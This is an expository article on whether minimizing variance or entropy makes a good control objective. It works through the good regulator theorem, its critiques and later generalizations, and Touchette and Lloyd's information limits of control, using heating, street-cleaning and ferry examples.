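# Predictable outcomes versus good outcomes: variance, entropy and risk as control objectives

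## What separates a predictable outcome from a good one?

A control objective is the number that a designer wants a controller or learning agent to maximize or minimize. Some objectives measure results directly, such as a factory's output or a spacecraft's distance from its course. Others measure how much the results vary. A paper mill may want to minimize variation in the thickness of its sheets, and an investor may prefer a steady return to a volatile one. Variation often costs money, and it is also a practical objective because a designer can compute it without first deciding what each result is worth.

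A measure of spread depends on how scattered outcomes are, not on which outcomes they are. Ranking results by lowest spread alone therefore puts a guaranteed bad result, which has no spread, ahead of an uncertain one that is good on average.

### Policies, outcomes and scores

A small heating problem illustrates each term. Days are cold or mild with equal probability. Without heating, a room settles at 5 °C on cold days and 25 °C on mild ones. The heater has three settings: off, half (which adds 20 degrees) and full (which adds 40). The occupant wants the room at 25 °C.

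A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes, here a heater setting for each kind of day. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, writes it as P(R|S), the probability of each action R given the state S of the surroundings, so a policy can choose actions at random. Each policy produces an outcome distribution, the probabilities of the possible results Z. If the heater never runs, the outcome is 5 °C or 25 °C, each with probability one half.

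Expected utility is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the occupant scores 25 °C as 1 and any other temperature as 0. Never heating then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its own mean. Under the same policy, the mean is 15 °C and both outcomes lie 10 degrees from it, so the variance is 100. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 10 degrees.

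Entropy takes slightly more work, because it rests on a prior notion, surprise. Ozgur (2024), in *Probability and Entropy*, asks for a measure of surprise that falls as an event becomes more probable, changes without jumps, and adds up when two independent events both happen. Only one formula meets all three requirements: the surprise of an event with probability p is log(1/p), up to the choice of the logarithm's base. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so an event with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise and an event with probability 1/8 carries three. Entropy is the average surprise:

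H(Z) = Σ P(z) log(1/P(z))

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log M, when M outcomes are equally likely. The unheated room has two equally likely temperatures, so its entropy is 1 bit.

| Policy | Room temperature | Expected utility | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never heat | 5 or 25 °C, equally likely | 0.5 | 100 | 1 bit |
| Half on cold days, off on mild days | always 25 °C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
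| Half every day | 25 or 45 °C, equally likely | 0.5 | 100 | 1 bit |
| Full on cold days, half on mild days | always 45 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always delivers 25 °C and one that always delivers 45 °C score the same on both measures of spread. The 45 °C policy also scores better than leaving the heater off, even though the unheated room is comfortable half the time and the 45 °C room never is.

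The two kinds of score in the table also differ in how they combine cases. Expected utility is a sum over cases, so a designer can pick the best action for cold days and mild days separately. This doesn't work for entropy because several low-entropy distributions can mix into a high-entropy one, as Harwood points out in a later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Running the heater at half every day makes the temperature certain on cold days (25 °C) and on mild days (45 °C), but the mixture has an entropy of 1 bit. For an entropy minimizer, whether full heat is the right choice on a cold day therefore depends on what the heater does on mild days, and not on the occupant's comfort that day.

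### What a measure of spread leaves out

Variance stays the same when every outcome shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant c to Z also adds c to its mean, so each outcome's distance from the mean doesn't change, and neither does the average of the squared distances. Heating every room in a building by 15 degrees leaves the variance of each room's temperature unchanged.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so relabeling the outcomes does not change it, provided that different outcomes keep different labels. Ozgur states this directly after the definition. If 90% of patients recover after a treatment and 10% die, the entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. A treatment after which 90% die and 10% recover has exactly the same entropy. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, the two treatments also have the same variance, 0.09.

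The mathematics leaves out importance deliberately. In *Information Measures*, Scarlett (2022) sets out to quantify information "without any regard to significance or importance" because importance is usually too subjective to measure. This is sensible for sending messages down a wire, since the engineer's job is the same whether the message is a love letter or an invoice. But if a designer uses the same quantity as a controller's objective, that objective also leaves out how much each outcome matters.

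Variance and entropy can also disagree with each other. *Entropy of Discrete Random Variables* notes that variance depends on the numerical values of the outcomes, while entropy depends only on their probabilities. A room that is at 24 or 26 °C with equal probability has the same entropy as one at 0 or 50 °C, 1 bit, but the variances are 1 and 625. Entropy can even rank a room as better regulated when its variance is much higher. A room equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 22 to 28 °C has a variance of 4 and an entropy of 2.8 bits, while a room that is at 5 or 45 °C with equal probability has a variance of 400 and an entropy of only 1 bit.

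For quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, the usual entropy formula replaces the sum with an integral over a probability density. This entropy still does not change when all outcomes shift by the same amount, but it does change when they are stretched, so the same distribution of temperatures has a different entropy in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. Sorting temperatures into bins of a stated width avoids this problem.

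### Three thermostats

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proved the good regulator theorem, which is about controllers that keep the entropy of an outcome as low as possible. In the comments under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post about that theorem, one commenter objected that low entropy makes a distribution narrow but doesn't specify where its mean should be, and that nobody would ordinarily call this regulation. Harwood answered that low entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal, though not sufficient. For example, a thermostat could average 25 °C while the room was equally likely to be at any temperature between −25 and 75 °C, and a better thermostat would hold the room in a narrower band around 25 °C. The commenter replied that reaching the goal is what matters, and that a worse thermostat could hold an equally narrow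 band around 40 °C.

Suppose a designer wants three rooms to be at 25 °C, and this target stays the same whatever the controller does. The temperature in room A is uniformly distributed between −25 and 75 °C. The temperatures in rooms B and C both have a standard deviation of 1 °C, but the mean is 25 °C in room B and 40 °C in room C.

The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, so room A has a variance of 10,000/12, about 833. Rooms B and C each have a variance of 1. To bring the target in, the designer can use the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the target instead of from the mean. Write μ for the mean of Z and t for the target. Then

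Z − t = (Z − μ) + (μ − t)

and squaring both sides and averaging gives

E[(Z − t)²] = E[(Z − μ)²] + 2(μ − t) E[Z − μ] + (μ − t)²

The middle term vanishes, because the average deviation from the mean is zero by definition. What remains is the first of two identities that connect spread with goals:

mean squared error = variance + (distance of the mean from the target)²

| Room | Mean | Variance | Squared distance of mean from target | Mean squared error |
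|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 °C | 833 | 0 | 833 |
| B | 25 °C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 40 °C | 1 | 225 | 226 |

Entropy ranks the rooms in the same order as variance. With temperatures sorted into one-degree bins, room A has an entropy of about 6.6 bits. If temperatures in B and C follow a bell curve, each has about 2.1 bits.

Harwood's point holds between A and B, since both rooms average 25 °C and B is better only because its temperature varies less. The commenter's point holds between B and C, since they have the same spread but only B is habitable. The comparison of A with C is less clear than either side's example suggests. Squared error favours C, because A spends much of its time at lethal extremes. But if the occupant only cares whether the temperature is between 20 and 30 °C, A is better, because it is in that range 10% of the time and C almost never is. Neither the spread nor the mean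 is enough to rank the two rooms, so someone has to decide how bad a miss of 15 degrees is compared with a miss of 50.

A controller with a sufficiently wrong target also does worse on squared error. Harwood's earlier explainer describes a thermostat that brings a room to 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty, an example borrowed from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem. The variance is close to zero, but the room is about 152 °C above the correct target, so the mean squared error is about 23,000, nearly thirty times that of room A.

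The claim that low entropy is "often necessary" for a good outcome holds only when few outcomes count as good. Suppose room A's range is divided into its 100 one-degree bins, which gives a maximum entropy of 6.6 bits, and the goal is to land in either of the two bins around 25 °C. A controller that succeeds 99% of the time has an entropy of at most about 1.1 bits, even if its failures are spread evenly over the other 98 bins. If the goal is only to keep the pipes from freezing, a room equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 75 °C meets it every time with an entropy of 6.2 bits. Low entropy does not guarantee success at either goal.

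### The same split for entropy

Squared distance makes no sense for outcomes without a numerical scale, such as "recovers" and "dies", so entropy needs a different kind of target. The designer can supply a reference distribution q, which gives high probability to wanted outcomes and low probability to unwanted ones. Let p be the actual outcome distribution. The cross-entropy is the average, over what actually happens, of the surprise calculated from q:

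H(p, q) = Σ p(z) log(1/q(z))

Since 1/q(z) equals 1/p(z) multiplied by p(z)/q(z), the logarithm splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = Σ p(z) log(1/p(z)) + Σ p(z) log(p(z)/q(z))

The first sum is the entropy of p. The second is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), which measures how far the actual distribution lies from the reference. This gives the second identity:

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

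The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. The proof uses the fact that the natural logarithm of x never exceeds x − 1. The average of ln(q/p) under p, which is the negative of the divergence, is therefore at most the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, and that difference is at most zero. The divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping p and q generally changes its value.

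Suppose a designer sorts room temperatures into cold, comfortable and hot, and gives them reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Four rooms then score as follows, in bits.

| Actual distribution | Entropy | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comfortable | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Same as the reference | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Each of the three equally likely | 1.58 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
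| Always hot | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

The room that is always hot ties for the lowest entropy but has the highest cross-entropy, higher even than the room whose temperature is purely random. The rankings differ because cross-entropy adds the KL term, which is the only term that depends on the reference distribution.

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, interprets the two terms as separate tasks, making the world more predictable and making it resemble a chosen model, and uses the identity to rewrite goals as coding problems. These tasks can conflict. The room that matches the reference exactly has zero KL divergence but higher cross-entropy than the room that is always comfortable. As Little explains, cross-entropy is linear in the actual probabilities when q is held constant, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the outcome that q rates most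 likely. A designer who wants the world to match the reference, including its variety, should therefore minimize the KL divergence, because minimizing cross-entropy produces only the reference's most likely outcome.

Each identity splits a score into a spread term that doesn't depend on the target and a second term that does. An objective that keeps only the spread term therefore doesn't depend on the target either, and optimizing it further won't change that.

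### When less spread is a better result

The first identity shows when dropping the second term does no harm. Suppose the true cost of an outcome grows with its squared distance from the target. If every available policy has its mean at the target, the second term is zero and variance alone determines the expected cost. Choosing between rooms A and B is a problem of this kind.

If the policy cannot change the mean, ranking policies by variance is still correct, even when the mean is wrong. For example, a controller that can damp a room's temperature swings but cannot shift its average from 40 °C has a cost equal to the variance plus a fixed 225. The policy with the least variance is therefore the best available, but the room is still too hot, and reporting only its low variance would not show this.

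When the policy can move the mean, a quadratic cost counts one unit of variance the same as one unit of squared distance between the mean and the target. In room A, a controller that removed nearly all the variance could let the mean drift by almost 29 degrees before it did more harm than good. In room B, removing variance can reduce the cost by at most 1, so a drift of more than one degree always does more harm than good. Minimizing variance alone sets no limit on the drift in either room.

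The assumption of a quadratic cost matters as much as the position of the mean. Suppose an occupant is comfortable anywhere between 20 and 30 °C, and two rooms both average 25 °C. The first is at 21 or 29 °C with equal probability. The second is at 25 °C nine times in ten and otherwise at 15 or 35 °C. The second room has lower variance (10 against 16) and lower entropy (0.57 bits against 1), but it is the only one that is ever uncomfortable. Part of the principle still holds under a weaker condition than a quadratic cost. If the cost curve is convex (bowl-shaped, with no dips or plateaus on the way up), pulling every outcome proportionally closer to an unchanged mean can never raise the average cost. A threshold cost doesn't provide even that guarantee. A room that is always at 15 °C never reaches the comfortable range, whereas the unheated room from the first example, with the same mean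 and a variance of 100, reaches it every other day.

In the simplest case, a policy either succeeds, with probability s, or fails. The entropy of the outcome and its variance, s(1 − s), are both highest at s = 0.5 and fall on either side. Raising the success rate therefore makes the outcome more predictable when s is above one half, but less predictable when it is below. For example, a policy that succeeds 30% of the time has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Raising its success rate to 50% increases the entropy to 1 bit, while cutting it to 10% lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. An optimizer that reduces entropy in small steps would take this policy from 30% success to certain failure.

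### Spread of what?

Whether a system counts as predictable can depend on which quantity's variance or entropy is measured. Suppose a heater picks 15 or 35 °C at random each morning, with equal probability, and holds the room at that temperature all day. The night before, the next day's final temperature has a variance of 100. During the day, anyone with a thermometer can predict the temperature an hour ahead perfectly. Similarly, an agent that earns 0 and 10 on alternate steps always collects 50 over ten steps, so its total reward has no variance, but the variance across steps is 25.

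Control engineers usually measure the spread of the final outcome or of the next step. In risk-averse reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and is penalized for uncertainty, the measure is often the spread of the total reward. For agents that minimize surprise, it is the spread of the states they visit. An agent that cycles endlessly through eight states, spending equal time in each, has 3 bits of entropy over states even though every next step is certain. With a language model, the spread may be in the model's own output probabilities rather than in the outside world. A model that gives one of two possible answers a probability of 0.99 has an output entropy of about 0.08 bits, whether that answer is right or wrong.

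## Why does the good regulator theorem count doing nothing as good regulation?

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, researchers in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), set out to prove that a controller must be a model of whatever it controls. Designers already built such models, for example of the air traffic around New York, but they couldn't be sure that another approach wouldn't have worked as well. Conant and Ashby hoped to settle the question with a theorem, which required an exact definition of successful control. They listed three and chose the one that defines success as the lowest possible entropy of the outcome.

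### From good events to low entropy

Conant and Ashby describe a control problem with five sets of events, a scheme they credit to Sommerhoff. At an airport, D contains the disturbances, such as snow, changing demand and mechanical emergencies. S contains the state of the rest of the system, such as the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel. R contains the events in the control tower. S and R determine the outcome through a fixed function, Z = ψ(R, S). Z contains everything that can happen at the airport, and G is the subset of Z containing the good events.

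Their other example is a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The disturbances, D, are the bird's angle of flight, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. R contains the variables in the hunter's brain, and G contains the events in which the shot hits the bird. The hunter is a good regulator if and only if the outcome lies in G for every value of D. Conant and Ashby write that this definition covers the great majority of what people accept as regulation.

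Conant and Ashby then mention two alternatives. When outcomes lie on a numerical scale, success can mean a small root-mean-square (the square root of the average squared value). Success can also mean a small entropy H(Z). They use entropy for the rest of the paper because it also applies to outcomes that an observer can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

Entropy needs no numerical scale, which is an advantage over the root-mean-square but not over G. A list of good species doesn't need a scale either, and Conant and Ashby point out that the definition based on G doesn't require one. Yet neither the theorem nor its proof uses G.

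Conant and Ashby connect the definitions by observing that a completely constant outcome has zero entropy and zero root-mean-square, though they concede that a mathematician could devise cases in which the two measures are independent. The root-mean-square is zero, however, only if the constant value is the zero of the scale. Suppose Z is the difference between a room's temperature and the desired 25 °C. A room that is always at 40 °C then has an entropy of 0 and a root-mean-square of 15 °C. Both measures are zero for every constant outcome only if Z is the deviation from its own mean. The root-mean-square is then the standard deviation, which no longer depends on the target.

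### The theorem and its proof

In the proof, the system's states occur with fixed probabilities p(S). The regulator observes the state exactly and follows a policy p(R|S), which may be random. ψ then determines the outcome Z with no further randomness. A regulator is optimal if no other policy gives a lower outcome entropy H(Z). An ordinary thermostat works differently because it reacts to the room's temperature, which is the outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this kind of control as inferior because it cannot bring the entropy to zero.

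The main step is a lemma. If an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both actions must lead to the same outcome. Suppose they didn't, so that in some state the regulator takes r₁, which leads to z₁, on some occasions and r₂, which leads to z₂, on others. A designer could then shift a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal. This always lowers the entropy. If a is the larger of the two probabilities, b is the smaller, and an amount δ moves from b to a, then the entropy changes at the rate

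log((b − δ)/(a + δ))

which is negative because the numerator is smaller than the denominator. A better regulator therefore exists, and the original one was not optimal after all.

Suppose an airport diverts 60% of its flights, lands 30% on time and lands 10% late, for an entropy of 1.30 bits. In one state, which occurs 20% of the time, the tower tosses a coin between diverting a flight and landing it on time. If the tower always diverts in that state, the figures become 70%, 20% and 10%, and the entropy falls to 1.16 bits. If it always lands the flight on time, they become 50%, 40% and 10%, and the entropy rises to 1.36 bits. The step in the proof leads to diversion because diversion is already the more common outcome. If most flights were landing on time, the same step would lead to landing on time.

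Given the lemma, any randomness in the policy has no effect on the outcome. The designer can therefore choose one permitted action for each state and have the regulator always take it. This gives the theorem that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from S to R, where each state of the system determines one action. "Simplest" here means only that the regulator has no unnecessary randomness.

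Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome distribution, since the alternative would only complicate the proof. Harwood later showed that the proof doesn't need this assumption. The assumption also excludes the case that matters most to a designer, in which optimal regulators produce different outcomes. For example, one regulator might keep a room always at 25 °C and another might keep it always at 45 °C.

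The theorem also establishes less about models than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby state in their abstract that the best regulator must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that the two correspond one to one. But they prove only that a mapping exists, and a mapping can send every state to the same action. A passive policy does this, so someone watching the regulator would learn nothing about the system.

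### Streets full of garbage

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, criticized the theorem for defining a model so weakly that a regulator which merely copies S would qualify, and for assuming perfect knowledge of S. Wentworth also noted that the theorem's objective is to minimize entropy instead of maximizing expected utility, but called this a choice and not a problem.

The good regulator theorem counts a regulator as good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, even if the outcome is bad. A commenter under the post thought this was a problem. Suppose a city's streets fill with garbage if nobody intervenes, so that full streets are an attractor. A regulator can try to keep the streets clean, but random events sometimes defeat its efforts, so the outcome is uncertain. If it does nothing, the streets are certain to be full of garbage. Doing nothing therefore minimizes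 the entropy, and under the theorem the idle regulator counts as a good one that has built a model of its environment.

The example works without random influences hidden from the regulator, which the commenter worried might keep it from fitting the theorem. Let S be the weather, which is calm with probability 0.8 and stormy with probability 0.2, and let the regulator see the weather before it acts. The weather and the regulator's action together determine the outcome exactly. The streets end up clean if the regulator cleans them in calm weather, and full of garbage otherwise. To compare all three definitions of success, let G contain only clean streets, and score the amount of garbage as 0 for clean streets and 1 for full ones.

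| Policy | Outcome in G | Root-mean-square garbage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean every day | 80% of days | 0.45 | 0.72 bits |
| Clean on calm days only | 80% of days | 0.45 | 0.72 bits |
| Clean during storms only | never | 1 | 0 |
| Never clean | never | 1 | 0 |

No policy passes the strict test that Conant and Ashby apply to the hunter, because nothing keeps the streets clean in a storm. Cleaning still ranks first by both the share of days in G and the root-mean-square, but it ranks last by entropy.

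Cleaning only during storms, when cleaning is useless, is as optimal as doing nothing, because the outcome also has zero entropy. This policy also has the one-to-one correspondence described in the abstract, since you can tell the weather from whether the sweepers are out. So a regulator can track its environment perfectly, minimize the entropy of the outcome and still leave the streets full of garbage every day. If sweeping costs money, never cleaning is the cheaper policy.

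Better cleaning equipment wouldn't necessarily change the ranking. If cleaning worked on 99% of days, its entropy would be 0.08 bits, still higher than the zero bits for never cleaning. If wind occasionally cleared the streets, so that neglect left garbage on only 90% of days, never cleaning would have an entropy of 0.47 bits. Cleaning every day would then have lower entropy only if it worked more than 90% of the time. When the streets can only be clean or full of garbage, and each policy has one usual result, the policy that produces its usual result more reliably has lower entropy.

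If the regulator cleans on a fraction q of calm days, the streets are clean with probability 0.8q. Entropy is highest when this probability is one half, at q = 0.625. A designer who adjusts q in small steps to lower the entropy therefore ends up with a regulator that cleans on every calm day if q starts above 0.625, and never cleans if q starts below.

### Good, or merely regular?

Another reader defended the theorem by saying "good regulator" means good at keeping the outcome regular rather than good at producing good outcomes. Conant and Ashby explicitly define successful regulation as minimal H(Z) and never claim that this is the same as maximizing utility. Harwood makes a similar point in the comments under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, where he describes a regulator as something that restricts the range of outcomes and suggests that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem"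 might have been a better name.

Reading "good" as "regular" is correct for the theorem and removes any contradiction from the garbage example, but it doesn't fit the examples that Conant and Ashby use to explain regulation. A hunter with an unloaded gun misses every pheasant, so the outcome has zero entropy, while a hunter who hits seven birds in ten has an entropy of 0.88 bits. By this definition, the hunter with the unloaded gun is the better regulator, and is as good as a hunter who never misses. Similarly, a control tower that turned away every aircraft would produce the same event every time, but Conant and Ashby introduce the tower as something that should keep events in G despite snow and emergencies.

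The defense also leaves the paper's most ambitious conclusion unsupported. Conant and Ashby infer that the brain, insofar as it succeeds as a regulator for its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. Survival is a good event in the sense of G. But certain death has zero entropy, so a proof about minimal entropy doesn't establish what a brain needs for survival unless staying alive is also the least uncertain outcome available. The same problem affects their advice to airport designers that making a model is compulsory. Before relying on that advice, a designer would have to show that the airport's best outcomes are also its most predictable ones.

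Wentworth answered the garbage objection differently, arguing that a designer can choose Z so that its entropy encodes a utility function. He agreed that the original proof does not work for that construction. The objection still applies to outcomes as Conant and Ashby describe them.

### Why one case affects another

On a calm day in the garbage example, the choice to clean or not fully determines whether the streets end up clean, so neither option involves any uncertainty. The entropy minimizer still leaves the garbage where it is, because storms will leave garbage too and the minimizer can make all days alike only by making the calm ones as bad as the stormy ones.

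Expected utility never creates this pressure, because it is a sum with a separate term for each observation. The entropy formula replaces an outcome's utility with log p(z), the logarithm of the outcome's overall probability across all cases. An outcome therefore scores better the more often the agent produces it in other cases.

An agent may even give up a result that is both better and more predictable. Suppose a ferry captain is equally likely to get a good or a bad forecast each morning. After a bad forecast, the ferry always arrives late. After a good one, the captain can take the direct route and always arrive on time, or go around an island and arrive late nine times in ten.

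| Route after a good forecast | Late overall | Entropy given a good forecast | Overall entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| Around the island | 95% | 0.47 bits | 0.29 bits |

Passengers who travel after a good forecast would prefer the direct route, and they could plan around it with complete confidence. Minimizing the overall entropy still requires taking them around the island. If the company buys a ship that also arrives on time after bad forecasts, the direct route becomes optimal after good forecasts, even though nothing about those days has changed. With the old ship, bad forecasts only have to make up more than one day in eleven for the detour to have the lower entropy.

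If X is what the agent observes, a standard identity in information theory shows where the pressure comes from:

H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(X; Z)

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains after the observation. The second is the mutual information, the average amount by which the observation reduces that uncertainty. On the direct route the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit, because one can tell from the forecast whether the ferry will be late. In the garbage example, the 0.72 bits for cleaning are also entirely mutual information. Minimizing H(Z) penalizes the regulator for getting better results when conditions allow them.

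A designer could instead minimize the conditional entropy. This is an average over observations, so the agent can again treat each one separately, and the captain would take the direct route. But in the garbage example, every deterministic policy has a conditional entropy of zero. The regulator would no longer have a reason to match the worst days, but it would still have no reason to clean.

### Changing the goal or keeping it

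Wentworth replaced entropy with expected utility. His regulator observes X, which may carry only partial information about the system's state S, and chooses the action that maximizes expected utility given X. If two observations imply the same probabilities for the system's states, the same actions maximize expected utility after both, so a regulator without needless variation will take the same action. Its action therefore depends on X only through the posterior distribution P(S|X).

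With a utility of 1 for clean streets and 0 for full ones, this regulator cleans on every calm day. It may also clean in storms, since its actions make no difference then. "Clean every day" is therefore an optimal policy under expected utility, even though it ignores the weather, as "never clean" does. A regulator that always takes the same action hasn't necessarily failed, because one action may be best in every state. The objective determines which action that is.

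Wentworth wanted a stronger result, in which the regulator must store a model. He added a second observation, Y, that arrives later and determines which task the regulator faces. Until then, the regulator can keep only a summary M of what it learned from X, and M must hold as little information as possible while still allowing optimal decisions. Suppose a city worker hears in the evening that the chance of a storm tomorrow is either 20% or 60%, and receives a task in the morning. If the only possible task is cleaning the streets, the worker doesn't need to remember the forecast. If the task might instead be deciding whether to set up a market stall that earns 2 in calm weather and loses 3 in a storm, the worker does need to remember it, because the stall has an expected gain of 1 at 20% and an expected loss of 1 at 60%. When the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different posteriors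 require different decisions in at least one task, M must correspond one to one with the posterior.

Wentworth was unsure whether his first result would also hold for minimal entropy, because the best response to one observation depends on the responses to others. Harwood proved that it does hold. Harwood's version keeps minimal H(Z) as the criterion, lets the regulator observe only X, and allows randomness in how the outcome depends on S and R.

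The proof deals with the interaction between cases by treating the outcome distribution as a whole. Fix what the regulator does after every other observation, and suppose that after x it takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. Let A be the overall outcome distribution if it always took r₁ after x, and B the overall distribution if it always took r₂. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and entropy is concave, which means that

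H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B)

The right-hand side is an average of two numbers, so it is at least as large as the smaller one. Always taking one of the two actions is therefore at least as good as mixing them, and strictly better unless A and B are the same. For example, if the ferry captain tosses a coin between the routes after each good forecast, the ferry is late 72.5% of the time and the entropy is 0.85 bits. The two pure policies average 0.64 bits, and the detour alone gives 0.29.

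Harwood's theorem covers many more situations than the original, including the city the commenter first described, where the sweepers don't know the weather in advance. The entropies there are still 0.72 bits for cleaning every day and 0 for never cleaning. Harwood acknowledges that in some setups a good regulator responds to every input with the same action. Relaxing the assumptions about knowledge and noise, as he did, doesn't solve the garbage problem, which comes from the entropy criterion.

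Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, also rewards simple outcomes but compares them with the outcomes when the regulator is switched off. His measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given record. A regulator is good if the record of outcomes is less complex with it than without it. Doing nothing earns no credit because it equals the baseline. Cleaning scores worse than doing nothing, because a thousand days of uninterrupted garbage have a very short description, while a thousand days of cleaning produce a record that follows the weather. If the weather is random, describing that record takes roughly 720 bits. Ruffini advises choosing a record that isn't already simple without the regulator, which would exclude this city from the comparison.

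### Staying inside a good set

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) returns to defining regulation by good outcomes. An agent and its environment each have a state, and both states change step by step without randomness. An observer chooses a good set of combined states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of combined states, called a regulating set, lies inside the good set and the system never leaves it once inside.

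They prove that an observer can interpret every such agent as having beliefs. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it in the regulating set. This list is what the agent "believes" is possible. When a sensor reading changes the agent's internal state, the new list is consistent with ruling out whatever the reading excludes. The agent also always "believes" that its goal is met, because the regulating set lies inside the good set.

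A regulator's beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has a single internal state and no sensors, so its one belief, that the door is in a state from which it will stay open, never changes. By this definition the doorstop is a good regulator. Virgo and colleagues, unlike Conant and Ashby, don't conclude that designers should always begin by building a model. Doing nothing can count as good regulation here because the door stays open and somebody wanted it open, not because its position is predictable.

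A regulator can meet the definition even if it succeeds from only one starting state. A pencil balanced exactly on its point stays there if nothing disturbs it. That state alone is a complete regulating set, so an agent that never moves is technically a good regulator of upright pencils, although it would fail if the pencil tilted even slightly.

The definition does not allow the system to leave the good set afterwards. Suppose a storm hits the city every fifth day and the good set contains only clean streets. Never cleaning now fails, as it should. Cleaning every day also fails, because a storm arrives within five days of any starting point and takes the system out of the good set, even though this policy keeps the streets clean on four days out of five and never cleaning keeps them clean on none.

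## How can steering be told apart from a system that settles by itself?

A predictable outcome is weak evidence that a controller steered toward it. A doorstop keeps a door open without observing anything, and a city's streets predictably fill with garbage when nobody sweeps them, even though nobody is aiming for that. A better test is whether the outcome is more predictable than a controller could have made it without observing the system.

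Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, turned this comparison into a theorem about a single step of control. A system starts in a random state X, and a controller takes an action A. Together, and perhaps with some noise, these determine the system's next state Y. An open-loop controller chooses its action without regard to X, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller's action depends on X, like a heater with a thermometer. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, calls these blind and sighted policies.

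### What an observation can buy

Applied to the state and the action, mutual information is the entropy of the state minus its conditional entropy once the action is known:

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

If cold and mild days are equally likely and a heater runs only on cold ones, the mutual information between the weather and the heater's setting is 1 bit, because the setting is enough to tell which kind of day it is. The mutual information is zero for a heater that runs on a timer regardless of the weather.

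Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Touchette and Lloyd proved that every policy satisfies

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond B. The guide compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs work like a blind policy because they muffle sounds without detecting them. The headphones detect the incoming sound and emit an inverted wave, which cancels the noise only because it depends on that sound.

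The pair's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives a short proof. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes a particular action a. The starting states on those occasions have the distribution P(X|a), and a blind policy that always took a would produce the same results from that distribution. The entropy therefore cannot fall by more than B:

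H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B

Averaging over the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B. Knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Therefore H(X) − H(Y) is at most H(X) − H(X|A) + B, which is the theorem.

### Eight states

Suppose a system is equally likely to be in any of eight states, numbered 1 to 8, so its entropy is 3 bits. Every available action is a permutation, which rearranges the states without merging any of them. A blind permutation cannot lower the entropy, so B is zero.

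A controller with a one-bit sensor can detect only whether the state is in the lower half (1 to 4) or the upper half (5 to 8). If it leaves the lower states alone and subtracts 4 from the upper ones, the system has an equal chance of being in state 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its entropy is 2 bits. The controller has removed one bit, and by the theorem no other rule could remove more with this sensor. With three bits of observation, a controller could bring the system to a single state.

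A controller can also act on an observation without removing any entropy. If it leaves the lower states alone and swaps 5 with 6 and 7 with 8, its action still carries one bit of information about the starting state, but all eight final states remain equally likely.

A reset action that sends every state to state 1 removes all 3 bits with no observation, and adding it raises B to 3. In a related result, *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that an agent that overwrites a quantity with a constant can be certain of the new value while knowing nothing about the hidden state. For example, someone who wipes a whiteboard knows it is blank without having read it.

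Once a reset is available, the theorem doesn't separate controllers that observe the system from those that don't. One controller might read the state with a three-bit sensor and choose the permutation that takes it to state 1, while another resets the system to state 1 without observing it. Both remove 3 bits of entropy, so the amount removed doesn't measure effort. It doesn't measure intent either, because a reset to state 8 removes as much entropy as a reset to state 1, whichever state the designer wanted. Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy.

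The theorem is more revealing for systems that don't settle by themselves. Touchette and Lloyd apply it to a chaotic system in which every available action spreads nearby states apart. If each action doubles the range of possible positions, B is −1 bit. A controller then needs at least one bit of information per step just to stop the range from growing.

### Inferring observation from results

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what makes something an agent, use the theorem in reverse. If a system's entropy falls by more than B, the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's action is at least the excess. An observer can calculate this minimum without seeing the controller's actions.

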